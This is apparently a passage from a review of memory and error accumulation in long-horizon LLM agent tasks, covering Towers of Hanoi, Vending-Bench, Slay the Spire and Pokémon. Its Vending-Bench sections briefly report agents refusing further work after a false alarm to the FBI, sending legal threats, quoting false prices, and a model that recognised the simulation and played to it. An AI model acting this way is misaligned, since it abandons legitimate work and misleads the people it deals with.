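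H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy matter a great deal on long tasks. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a one-step test but makes the horizon ten times longer. Evaluators use the same 50% threshold to measure the time horizons of real agents. To have an even chance of completing a million steps, a model could average only about one error per 1.5 million steps.

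The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them.

### Twenty disks, one move per call

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got past this limit by correcting errors at every step. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. Leading models that had to write out a whole solution usually managed five or six disks, or up to 63 moves, but their success rate fell to zero with more disks.

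In the team's system, MAKER, each call makes one move. The model receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns the next move and the resulting position, which the scaffold passes to the next call. Nothing else carries over, so the prompt stays about the same length throughout the run. In earlier tests on random steps, error rates stayed roughly constant as the number of disks increased.

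The scaffold rejects any answer that has the wrong format or is longer than 750 tokens, since very long answers often come from a model repeating itself. The error rate is roughly 1 in 1,000 for shorter answers but about 1 in 10 once an answer passes 700 tokens. The format check also confirms that each disk appears exactly once, but it doesn't check whether the move is legal.

The scaffold also takes a vote. It puts the same question to the model repeatedly until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes. If a single wrong answer competes with the right one, the right one wins with probability

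1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect run:

| Accuracy of one answer | Lead of 1 vote | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 0% | 34% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 0% | 35% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |

The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long needs only a slightly larger lead. But the method depends on small steps. If each call had to produce many moves, two answers would rarely agree on all of them, and the cost of the calls would rise exponentially with the number of moves per call.

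Meyerson and colleagues estimated the cost for several models before the full run. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap model, which saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models. The reasoning model o3-mini made fewer errors but would have cost more overall. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, had the lowest projected cost, but the service hosting it was less reliable. An answer needed a lead of three votes to be accepted, so each step took at least three calls and the full run took over three million.

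The system made every move correctly.

### When several answers share a mistake

Voting works best when errors are independent. In a preliminary test, the team ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random steps, and it never got the same step wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two answers to a step were both wrong more often than chance would predict, especially when the team accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Rejecting such answers made these shared errors less common.

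Step 10,241 took 18 votes before the right answer won. The prompt lists each peg's disks with the top disk last. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read one list from the wrong end and mistook disk 14 for the top disk, which was disk 2. It then put disk 13 on top of disk 14, an illegal move. Some answers wrote the resulting position differently from others, so their votes counted separately.

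If a wrong answer is more likely than the right one at any step, requiring a larger lead in the vote makes failure more likely. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes to reduce shared errors.

### What people worked out in advance

The prompt contains a complete strategy. The model moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve that disk. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. A short program could follow these two rules. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out a very long task reliably.

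They also decided what counts as a step and what the next call needs to know. For most memory stores, deciding what the next call needs is the hard part. In the MemGPT example, the model's notes left out the restaurant because nothing at that point suggested anyone would ask about it. In the Towers of Hanoi, the disk positions and the previous move are always enough, so the model never has to judge what is worth saving. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an announcement from the company whose lab led the work, describes the achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan" and leaves planning to later work.

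In a preliminary experiment, the model divided up the task itself. Several copies of gpt-4.1-mini proposed ways to split a multiplication problem into simpler parts, and others voted on the proposals and the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. That is encouraging, but multiplication has well-known ways of being broken up.

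The main experiment included no version with the full history and none without voting, so it doesn't show how much of the success came from the external state. By the formula's rough estimate, a run with one error per 1,000 steps and no voting has an even chance of lasting 693 steps, so passing the state along would not have been nearly enough by itself to reach a million. But voting on each move also relies on a small, well-defined state, so the contributions of the two can't be separated.

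### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues also supplied the plan and the facts, but they left the whole history in the context window. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a number from −99 to 99. At each turn it gets one or more words and must add their numbers to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after those two words is 57. If "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) come next, the total falls to −39.

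The first experiment gave seven open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, one word per turn and required them to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though the task requires no knowledge beyond the dictionary. By the 15th turn, fewer than half of the runs by the best model, Qwen3-32B, were still free of errors. Under the formula, a model with 99% accuracy per turn would fall below half after 69 turns.

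The models could look up numbers and add two numbers almost perfectly. Their accuracy declined when they had to add to a running total, and declined further when they also had to look up each number. This suggests that the main difficulty was keeping track of the state, which MAKER's scaffold makes easier by giving each call a fresh copy of it.

### The effect of a model's own errors

Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, varied how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

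Even when the history contained no errors, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect. But all of these models, including the largest, did worse as the number of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow mistakes with more mistakes.

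Reasoning removed the effect. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were right or wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Telling models to check their work was less effective because the checks used up the context window and contained errors.

Gemma3 12B also lasted longer when it was given only its most recent turns, and it did better the shorter that history was. The latest answer already contains the running total, so the model doesn't need the older turns. MAKER takes the same idea further by keeping only the previous move and the current position. An agent building software can't discard its history so freely, because an early decision may matter much later.

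Voting, which was essential to MAKER, barely helped Gemma3 12B. One likely reason is that every vote used the same history, including its errors. Another is that Gemma had to answer immediately, while gpt-4.1-mini wrote out its working before each move, and voting can't correct a step that the model usually gets wrong.

### How far reasoning extends a single call

Sinha and colleagues also gave models a long list of words in one turn and measured how many they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add up no more than six without reasoning, but the limits were much higher with it.

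| Model | Words added in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake per 10,000 words. None of these models used an external store, but they could write intermediate totals in their reasoning, which served as working memory inside the call. The results date from 2025, and all four models now have stronger successors. For tasks of this kind with a few thousand steps, a better model can therefore do much of what MAKER does with a scaffold.

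### Where the formula fails

These experiments contradict all three of the formula's assumptions. In the running-total task, accuracy fell over time and one error made the next more likely, so the formula overestimates the horizon if p comes from the first few steps. In MAKER, some steps were much harder than average, and the scaffold corrected errors. Correcting errors let the system go far beyond the formula's limit.

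Many practical tasks also allow correction. A coding agent can run its tests and fix a bug before it causes further damage. If a model with 99% accuracy fixes nine out of ten of its errors this way, its effective accuracy is 99.9%, and its horizon rises from 69 steps to 693.

Self-conditioning probably occurs in practical tasks too. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' annotations of failed agent runs and looked for cases where an early mistake led to repeated ones. They found this pattern in about 48% of failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. These are rough estimates, since it is often hard to say which step was wrong. In one ALFWorld failure, the agent didn't note which objects it had visited or what it had found, and it left the same details out of all its later notes.

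## Vending-Bench: long runs that fail despite unlimited notes

In the Towers of Hanoi run, people worked out in advance what each call needed to know, but in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) the model has to do this itself. The agent runs a simulated vending machine for weeks or months of game time and can keep unlimited notes. Each step is easy, but every model tested failed in some runs.

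### A small business with three kinds of notes

The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders stock by email and waits a few days for delivery. A second agent, standing in for a person on site, fills the vending machine, collects the cash and sets prices when told to. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies. A formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the weekday, the season, the weather and the variety of products.

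A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs use about 25 million tokens. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, which includes cash left in the machine and unsold stock at its wholesale price.

At each step, the model sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. To make up for this, the scaffold offers three stores without size limits:

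- a scratchpad for free text
- a key-value store, which files a piece of text under a name
- a database that the agent searches by meaning, using embeddings as in Smallville

As in MemGPT, the model decides when to write and read notes. But the scaffold is a basic loop, without MemGPT's running summary or its warning before old messages drop out of the context window.

The environment also keeps a good record of the business. The agent can check its inbox, stock and bank balance at any time, so it can look up an order that has dropped out of its history.

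### Nine models and one person

Each model had five runs. One person, with no prior knowledge of the task, did the same job for five hours through a chat interface. The last column shows when the history reached 30,000 tokens and the oldest messages began to drop out.

| | Mean net worth | Worst run | Days until sales stopped | Days until the window was full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
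| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of run) | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made far more than the person, but only three of its five runs made a profit, and the worst ended $24 below the starting balance. Four of the nine models lost money on average. The person did only one run, so we can't tell how much their results would vary, though they thought bankruptcy very unlikely.

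Newer models have long since replaced all nine, so these scores are mostly of historical interest. The way the runs failed is still informative.

### How the runs fell apart

Most failures began on the morning of the delivery date given in a confirmation email, when the agent acted as if the goods had arrived, although they might come later in the day. It told the on-site agent to restock, got an error, and tried to fix a problem that would have gone away once the goods arrived.

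In Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 days, the agent announced that it was closing the business. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it reported a financial crime to the FBI and then refused to do anything more. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods arrived, and then sent the supplier daily legal threats, with a deadline that shrank from 30 days to one second. In o3-mini's worst run, the model spent about 1,300 messages typing out what it was going to do instead of calling its tools.

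One run with Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered. After hundreds of useless messages, the model reread an email and noticed that the date was later than its attempt to restock. It then had the machine filled and made some sales.

The agent misread an email, and checking the stock again would have corrected the mistake, so none of this looks much like forgetting. Self-conditioning, which Sinha and colleagues found in the running-total task, may explain why so few runs recovered. Once an agent has sent dozens of alarmed messages, they make up much of the history the model reads before its next step.

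### Did the memory limit cause the collapses?

Backlund and Petersson doubted that full context windows caused the failures, because sales did not stop when the window filled. Sonnet kept selling for another 51 days on average, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its window was full. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167.

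That correlation is weak evidence because it depends on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro's mean and worst scores are identical, which suggests that only one of its runs counted. Leaving that model out raises the correlation among the other eight to 0.81. Even the higher correlation wouldn't prove that a full context window causes sales to stop, because an agent that takes fewer steps per day gets through more days before its window fills, and probably before it goes wrong.

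The input stops growing at 30,000 tokens, far below the 100,000 or more that these models could accept, and most of them kept selling after that point. This timing suggests that growing input alone did not cause the failures.

An agent loses no history until its context window is full, so forgetting can only cause failures after that point. Seven of the nine models stopped selling, on average, after their windows had filled, which is compatible with forgetting. For those seven, the better argument against forgetting is what the agents did during the runs.

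### More history, worse results

Backlund and Petersson also ran GPT-4o mini with the last 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens of history in view, and the agents with more history did worse. Both self-conditioning and the general loss of accuracy with longer inputs could explain this.

Agents in all three versions used the memory tools about the same amount, so those with less history did not make up for it with notes.

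This was a small test, with five runs per version and one weak model. Only two of the five runs in the standard version made a profit, so one lucky run could change the average a lot. The test also varied only the recent transcript. All three versions had the same unlimited memory stores, so the test did not measure how much the notes helped.

### Notes that nobody read

Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day, covering what had sold, what was in stock and whether the day had been good or bad, but it never retrieved any of these summaries.

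Writing the summaries may still have been useful. Backlund and Petersson suggest it could work like step-by-step reasoning. New summaries are also part of the recent history, so the model could presumably see the last few without opening the scratchpad. But writing a lot was not enough, because Haiku also used the scratchpad heavily and sold almost nothing.

The person used the scratchpad for suppliers' email addresses and account numbers. Those are dull notes, but every new order needs them.

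Unread notes are also a memory failure for the agent as a whole, because if the model never opens the store, its input is the same as if there were no store. The unlimited stores therefore rule out a lack of storage space as the problem, but not memory failure in general.

A better memory store would not necessarily have saved these runs. The scaffold relied on the model to read its notes, so a failure to read them is as much the model's failure as the memory's. The same was true when GPT-3.5 Turbo made poor use of MemGPT's functions. Reading the notes might not have helped with the deliveries either, because an agent that wrongly believed an order had arrived would probably have recorded it as delivered, then repeated the mistake when it read the note.

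A direct test would keep the model the same and have the scaffold put the notes in every prompt. Nobody ran this test on Vending-Bench, but a later study used such a scaffold on other tasks.

### Ten models with their notes always in view

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours, and planned three runs of each task with each model and scaffold.

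Their score gives credit for partial success. Each task has three to six subtasks with weights that add up to 1, and the score is the sum of the weights of the subtasks the agent completed correctly:

score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Here w is a subtask's weight, and c is 1 if the agent completed it and 0 if not. In one task, the agent has to speed up a web application that queries its database too often. Finding the cause is worth 0.25, reducing the queries 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20. An agent that completes only the first two scores 0.60, but under pass-or-fail scoring it would get 0.

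The basic scaffold shows the model the task, the conversation so far and the available tools at every step. The memory scaffold adds one function for saving notes. All saved notes appear in the model's instructions on every turn, so the model can't fail to retrieve them.

These are the average scores on tasks that would take a person at least half an hour:

| | Basic scaffold | With notes | Change |
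|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.90 | 0.87 | −0.03 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.85 | 0.71 | −0.14 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 0.76 | 0.73 | −0.03 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.71 | 0.58 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.59 | 0.59 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.58 | 0.55 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.36 | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.26 | 0.20 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.07 | −0.02 |

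No model did better with notes, and the average loss was about 0.05. Khanal and colleagues count six models as hurt and four as unaffected, but they classify the same loss of 0.03 as neutral for DeepSeek V3 and harmful for GLM-4.5 Air.

The small differences mean little. In an earlier trial with 19 tasks, Mistral Nemo gained 0.05 from notes and Llama 3.3 70B lost 0.13. In the full study, Nemo lost 0.06 and Llama lost only 0.03. The losses for Kimi K2.5 and Mistral Small are much harder to attribute to chance, because each average covers nearly 600 runs.

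Khanal and colleagues blame overhead. Saving a note uses a step, and the accumulated notes take up space on every turn. Runs had a limit of 70 steps and a budget of 120,000 input tokens. If that budget counts the input of every call, as it seems to, a 200-token note saved at step 10 of a 40-step run uses 6,000 tokens over the remaining 30 steps, or 5% of the budget.

This is plausible, but it doesn't explain which models lost most. Khanal and colleagues suggest that the notes mainly hurt middling models, which can use a scratchpad but can't handle the overhead. But Kimi K2.5 had the largest loss, and elsewhere they count it among the three strongest models, with DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5.

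### How far the ten-model result generalises

The notes had little use in these tasks. Each run started in a fresh workspace, so there was no earlier session to remember, and the notes mostly repeated the conversation so far, which the basic scaffold already showed the model.

Many of the tasks also took people a long time but required few steps from an agent. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need four to eight tool calls. Adding a login system to a web application, one of the long software tasks, typically takes 15 to 25 steps. By comparison, a vending-machine run has up to 2,000 messages.

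The result is good evidence against adding a scratchpad by default when the whole task fits in the context window. It agrees with *More Is Not Always Better*, where memory made almost no difference on short tasks. Khanal and colleagues overgeneralize when they call memory scaffolds counterproductive at long horizons. They tested no proprietary models and only one simple memory design, which had no way to delete or condense notes.

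Vending-Bench recommends saving the state of the task and restarting with an empty context window when an agent starts to flounder. The paper does not test this approach, which would need an external store.

### Vending-Bench scores since 2025

Andon Labs, the company that Backlund and Petersson founded, has since replaced the original test with *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent runs the machine for a simulated year, and its score is its final bank balance. The business is harder to run than in the original because suppliers may overcharge or cheat, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers close and customers demand refunds.

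By mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with an average of $16,484, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. Gemini's average is more than seven times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in the original test.

Part of the rise comes from the longer run. Sonnet's runs lasted roughly 124 days on average, which works out to a profit of about $14 a day, compared with about $44 a day for Gemini 4 Carbon. By this rough measure, the profit rate tripled even though suppliers had become more difficult and unsold stock no longer counted.

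The top-ranked models also no longer collapse. Andon Labs reports that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of decline, and are good at getting low prices.

The scaffold changed along with the models. Andon Labs added what it calls proper note-taking and reminder systems, and told the agents more clearly how it would score them. The context limit also rose from 30,000 to 69,000 tokens, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a web summary of the agents' instructions. It also lists a charge of $100 per million output tokens, so a 1,000-token daily summary would cost the business ten cents.

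The improvement since 2025 therefore comes from new models, new tools and new rules together. Comparisons within Vending-Bench 2 are more useful because the models presumably share the same tools. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives an average of $35 for Grok 4.3 and $10,537 for Grok 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol made $9,619 and its successor, GPT-6 Sol, made $14,428. Better note-taking tools alone can't explain these gaps, since the older models had them too. But each model wrote its own notes, so better notes may explain some of the difference.

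Newer models don't always score higher. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than Claude Opus 5, which made $11,182. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in November with $9,628. According to 新智元's report of Andon Labs' account, the model recognised that it was in a simulation and recalled from the published paper how the simulation calculates sales. It treated a supplier's closure as a trap, placed only small orders and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs said this caution only partly explained the weak result, and listed poor memory among the other problems.

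Memory errors are common in other models' runs too. Andon Labs says that models misremember prices all the time, so it counts a false price quoted to a supplier as a lie only if the true price was in the context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. An agent can evidently get many small facts wrong and still run a profitable business for a year.

Andon Labs could measure how much the new tools contributed by running Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the new tools and a current model with the old ones.

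## Slay the Spire and Pokémon: memory given to weaker and stronger models

Vending-Bench gave every model the same unlimited memory stores and never took them away, so it can't show whether better models get more out of memory. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported how much memory helped Fable 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.8 play Slay the Spire, a game in which the player fights through a tower with a deck of cards and adds new cards along the way. Access to memory files improved Fable 5's play three times as much as Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also reached the final act three times as often.

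Defeat in Slay the Spire ends the game, and the next one starts with a basic deck and a new random map. Notes from an earlier game can record how an enemy attacks or which cards work well together, but not what the next map will contain. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the files lasted from one game to the next. If they did, the gain came mostly from getting better at the game rather than from recovering a missing fact.

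### A threefold gain without the scores

The threefold difference between the two gains suggests that the benefit of memory depends on the model.

The size of that interaction is hard to judge because the announcement doesn't give scores, the number of games or a definition of performance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical report on the same model, has no Slay the Spire results in its capabilities chapter.

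Without the scores, readers can't tell how stable the ratio is. If Opus 4.8 gained 2 points and Fable 5 gained 6, an error of one point in the Opus figure would change "three times" to two or six times. The difference between the models' gains could also nearly disappear if the gains were measured as ratios instead of points, as in the earlier two-by-two example.

The comparison also doesn't show what Fable 5 did better. Anthropic says the model used its own notes, and a stronger player gets further and so has more to write down. Fable 5 may also have written clearer notes or made better use of them. Giving Opus 4.8 a copy of Fable 5's files would help separate these explanations, but Anthropic doesn't report trying this.

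Fable 5's advantage doesn't extend to every long task with notes. In Vending-Bench 2, which has its own system for managing context, Fable 5's best result was $5,680, slightly below Opus 4.8's $5,787. The system card also describes a case in which the model risked disrupting a meeting without first checking its memory, which contained a solution.

### A fresh prompt for every decision

*AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives far more detail about an agent for the sequel, Slay the Spire 2. The game's developer reports that people win only 16% of games at the lowest difficulty. In a public test, five setups with leading models won none.

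A typical game takes about 80 minutes and 67 calls to the main model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ordinary code or a cheaper model handles roughly 500 smaller decisions. The scaffold never appends the transcript of earlier decisions. It builds a new prompt each time from five layers:

- general instructions and the format for answers
- the current state of the game and the legal actions
- rules for the cards, enemies and objects involved
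- summaries of earlier games, which the paper calls episodic memory
- strategy guides, each with a condition that determines when it appears

In one example, the agent has won a fight on floor 7 and can add a card to its deck. The prompt contains a guide recommending damage-dealing cards early in the game, the rules for the cards on offer, the character's health and gold, and the two kinds of action available. In a later fight, the episodic memory contains a warning that the enemy becomes far more dangerous after the third round, with one attack that deals 43 damage.

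Within a game, the scaffold keeps a short "strategic thread" of the model's plans for its deck, and it can carry up to three messages from round to round of a fight. But the main part of the prompt stays at around 5,000 tokens however long the game lasts. The scaffold retrieves summaries and guides instead of passages from old logs, because two situations that look alike can require different moves if the decks differ.

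This arrangement resembles the Towers of Hanoi run, where each call received the current position instead of a history. The game stores the deck, health and map, so an agent with no notes can still see its current state. Unlike in Towers of Hanoi, nobody can write down a complete winning strategy for Slay the Spire 2, and the last two layers are meant to supply part of one.

### Fifty games with the layers switched on and off

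Cheng and colleagues played ten games in each of five conditions, all at the lowest difficulty. They froze the stores, so the agent couldn't learn between games. A win scores 100, and a loss scores the floor number reached plus about 17 points per boss defeated.

| | Wins out of 10 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt, no stores | 3 | 70.4 |
| Fuller prompt, no stores | 4 | 69.6 |
| Fuller prompt and human-written guides | 6 | 85.5 |
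| Fuller prompt and guides made from templates | 6 | 83.3 |
| Human-written guides and episode summaries | 6 | 82.1 |

The guides coincide with the largest improvement, but the samples are too small to establish that the improvement is real. Fisher's exact test on 3 wins against 6 gives p ≈ 0.37, so a gap at least this large would be quite common if the two conditions were equally good. Pooling the conditions gives 18 wins in 30 games with guides and 7 in 20 without, and p is still about 0.15. Reliably detecting a true difference between win rates of 30% and 60% would take around 40 games per condition.

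Episode summaries added no wins. They may be more useful at higher difficulty, as Cheng and colleagues suggest, but this experiment gives no evidence of that.

People wrote the guides in one condition and designed the templates for the other. So even if the gain from guides is real, the experiment tests the value of good advice stored outside the model, rather than how well Gemini can build up its own. *SkillsBench* similarly tested the value of human-curated skills.

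### Climbing the difficulty ladder

A second experiment let some agents update their memory stores between games. Each agent moved up one difficulty level after a win and retried the same level after a loss. Agents that updated their stores attempted levels as high as 6 to 8, while those that didn't got no further than levels 2 to 4.

The updating process is more cautious than the repeated rewriting that damaged GPT-5.4's notes on puzzles. A model looks for fights that went worse than usual and drafts a guide. The scaffold tries the draft three times and keeps it only if it helps at least twice and never does harm. It then checks whether the draft duplicates an existing guide, and a model judges its quality. Most drafts are rejected or merged into older guides. One surviving guide advises saving important cards on turns 2, 5, 8 and 11 against a boss that removes certain cards on those turns.

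This is the best sign in the paper that an agent can improve through its own store. But the sequences of games had unequal lengths, and an agent that loses keeps its level and tries again. An agent that played more games could therefore climb higher without better notes. Even an agent that never learns and wins 30% of its games would climb from level 0 to level 6, which takes six wins, in about 20 games on average. Win rates at each level would be a fairer measure than the highest level attempted.

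### Moving the store to Qwen and DeepSeek

Cheng and colleagues also gave the same store, unchanged, to two Chinese models, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It contained the human-written guides and summaries derived from Gemini's games.

| | Without the store | With the store | Change | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (10 games per cell) | 70.4 | 82.1 | +11.7 | 3, then 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (5 games per cell) | 41.3 | 33.8 | −7.5 | 0, then 0 |
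| Qwen 3.6 27B (5 games per cell) | 14.6 | 26.9 | +12.3 | 0, then 0 |

With memory, the strongest and weakest models gained almost the same number of points, while the middle one lost some. Unlike Anthropic's result, this doesn't suggest that stronger models benefit more. In percentage terms, the weakest model gained the most, at 84.5%, compared with 16.6% for Gemini, the strongest.

The choice of model affected the score much more than the store did. Gemini outscored Qwen by 55.8 points without the store and by 55.2 points with it. The best and worst of the four combinations of model and store differed by 67.5 points. Averaged over the two orders in which the model and store can be changed, the model accounts for about 55.5 of those points and the store for 12.

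These figures are rough. If one game gets past the first boss and ends on floor 33 instead of floor 17, a five-game average rises by nearly 7 points. A single game that ended on floor 17 instead of floor 33 could account for most of DeepSeek's decline. For all three models, the score without the store lies inside the 95% confidence interval for the score with it.

The two columns differ in prompt as well as store, with the basic prompt in the first and the fuller one in the second. The fuller prompt made almost no difference to Gemini's score, but the team didn't test it separately on the other two models. Qwen and DeepSeek also didn't play with stores built from their own games, so the transplant can't show whether they needed different notes or couldn't play well enough to use any.

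### Two agents that kept the transcript

The team then ran two publicly available agents, STS2MCP and CharTyr, that add each decision to a growing transcript. Both agents also used Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the same character and difficulty. Neither won any of its five games. On average, STS2MCP reached floor 17.6 and CharTyr reached floor 5.6, while Cheng and colleagues' agent without stores reached floor 39.2.

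One of STS2MCP's prompts grew to about 500,000 tokens. The two agents used 66 to 90 times as many new tokens per point scored, not counting cached text, and took about four times as long per floor.

This isn't a controlled test, so it doesn't show that the transcript ruined the agents' play. They had different instructions, tools and reasoning settings from the other agent, and ran on a slightly later version of the game. They called the model once per action, while the other agent could plan several actions in one call. CharTyr also kept attempting invalid actions, which led to early deaths.

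Cheng and colleagues' agent without stores won three games in the same scaffold as their agent with stores. Its wins show that the stored guides aren't the main reason for the gap, but the rest of the scaffold could be. The wins therefore don't support Cheng and colleagues' argument that the quality of their scaffold can't be the whole explanation. A proper test would add the transcript to their own agent and change nothing else, which they leave for later work.

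### Knowledge that the model already has

A model that knows a game from training may need fewer notes about it. In *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*, a blog post from March 2026, Claude Opus repeatedly misunderstood one character's "doom" effect. Opus had a knowledge base for notes but never recorded its confusion there or tried to find out how the effect worked. It played noticeably better with a character carried over from the original game, which people have discussed online for years.

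Pokémon raises the same issue on a much larger scale. The player explores towns and caves, trains a team of creatures and defeats a series of gym leaders, each of whom awards a badge. The early games have many published walkthroughs, and models have learned much of this material. But the models know little about how to solve individual puzzles, according to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a 2026 account by people who followed the public runs.

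### Notes, maps and helpers in the public runs

In 2025, Claude, Gemini and GPT models played Pokémon in public, each with a different scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 35,000 actions to complete a small part of Pokémon Red. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in 406 hours, and GPT-5 finished Red in 6,470 steps. The models can't be ranked by these figures, because a step in one scaffold may include many more button presses than a step in another.

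Claude's scaffold combined screenshots with text read from the game's internal memory. It also had a route finder, a knowledge base for notes and a second copy of Claude that criticised those notes. Gemini had a small map, data on walkable squares, and separate agents with ready-made prompts for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles.

Only some of these aids are memory. The knowledge base records what has happened, and a map can record places the model has seen. A route finder is a tool, and data on walkable squares makes up for weak vision.

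Models also differed in how well they used their notes. According to Hu's (2026) summary in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares two models after 14,000 steps of Pokémon. Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was stuck in the second town. Opus 4.6 had 10 files sorted into folders, including one of lessons from its own failures, and had won three badges. This fits Anthropic's claim about Slay the Spire, but the comparison included no run without notes, so the better files could be as much a result of better play as a cause of it.

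Good notes helped later models in some places. Opus 4.5 remembered an important item it had left behind and used its notes to return to it quickly. But in a mansion with switches and moving barriers, it kept writing incorrect notes and took 112,000 steps to find the key.

Opus 4.6 got as far as Victory Road, a cave where the player has to push boulders onto floor switches. It stayed there for months because it didn't reliably recognise the switches. One viewer recalled that the model had once written down what a switch looked like, then deleted the note while tidying its files.

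Opus 4.7 finally finished Red in May 2026. It could recognise the switches, which the 2026 account treats as the decisive improvement. According to another viewer, it also kept good notes on the puzzles it had solved and efficiently solved each one several more times, although it didn't need to. The developer had also changed the scaffold, adding tools for zooming in and saving screenshots and allowing more button presses per step, but had earlier removed the critic and some visual hints. Nobody reran the older models with the new scaffold, because a full game takes too long and costs too much.

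Gemini's scaffold also shrank over time. A later run finished Pokémon Blue without the map, the data on walkable squares or the ready-made helper agents, although the model could still write its own programs to find routes. According to *Agent Harness Design*, scaffolds contain assumptions about what a model can't do, and these go out of date as models improve.

### FireRed from screenshots

Fable 5 went further and finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, using only screenshots. Anthropic says the scaffold provided no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the game, and that earlier Claude models had struggled even with such help.

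The model had evidently taken over work that the older scaffolds did, such as reading the scene and finding a way through it. But a full game produces far more screenshots than a context window can hold, so the agent almost certainly still needed summaries or notes as memory. The saved game keeps the team, items and position, but not which paths the player has already tried or why it came to a particular building. Anthropic doesn't describe what the scaffold carried forward, how many steps the run took or how many attempts the model made.

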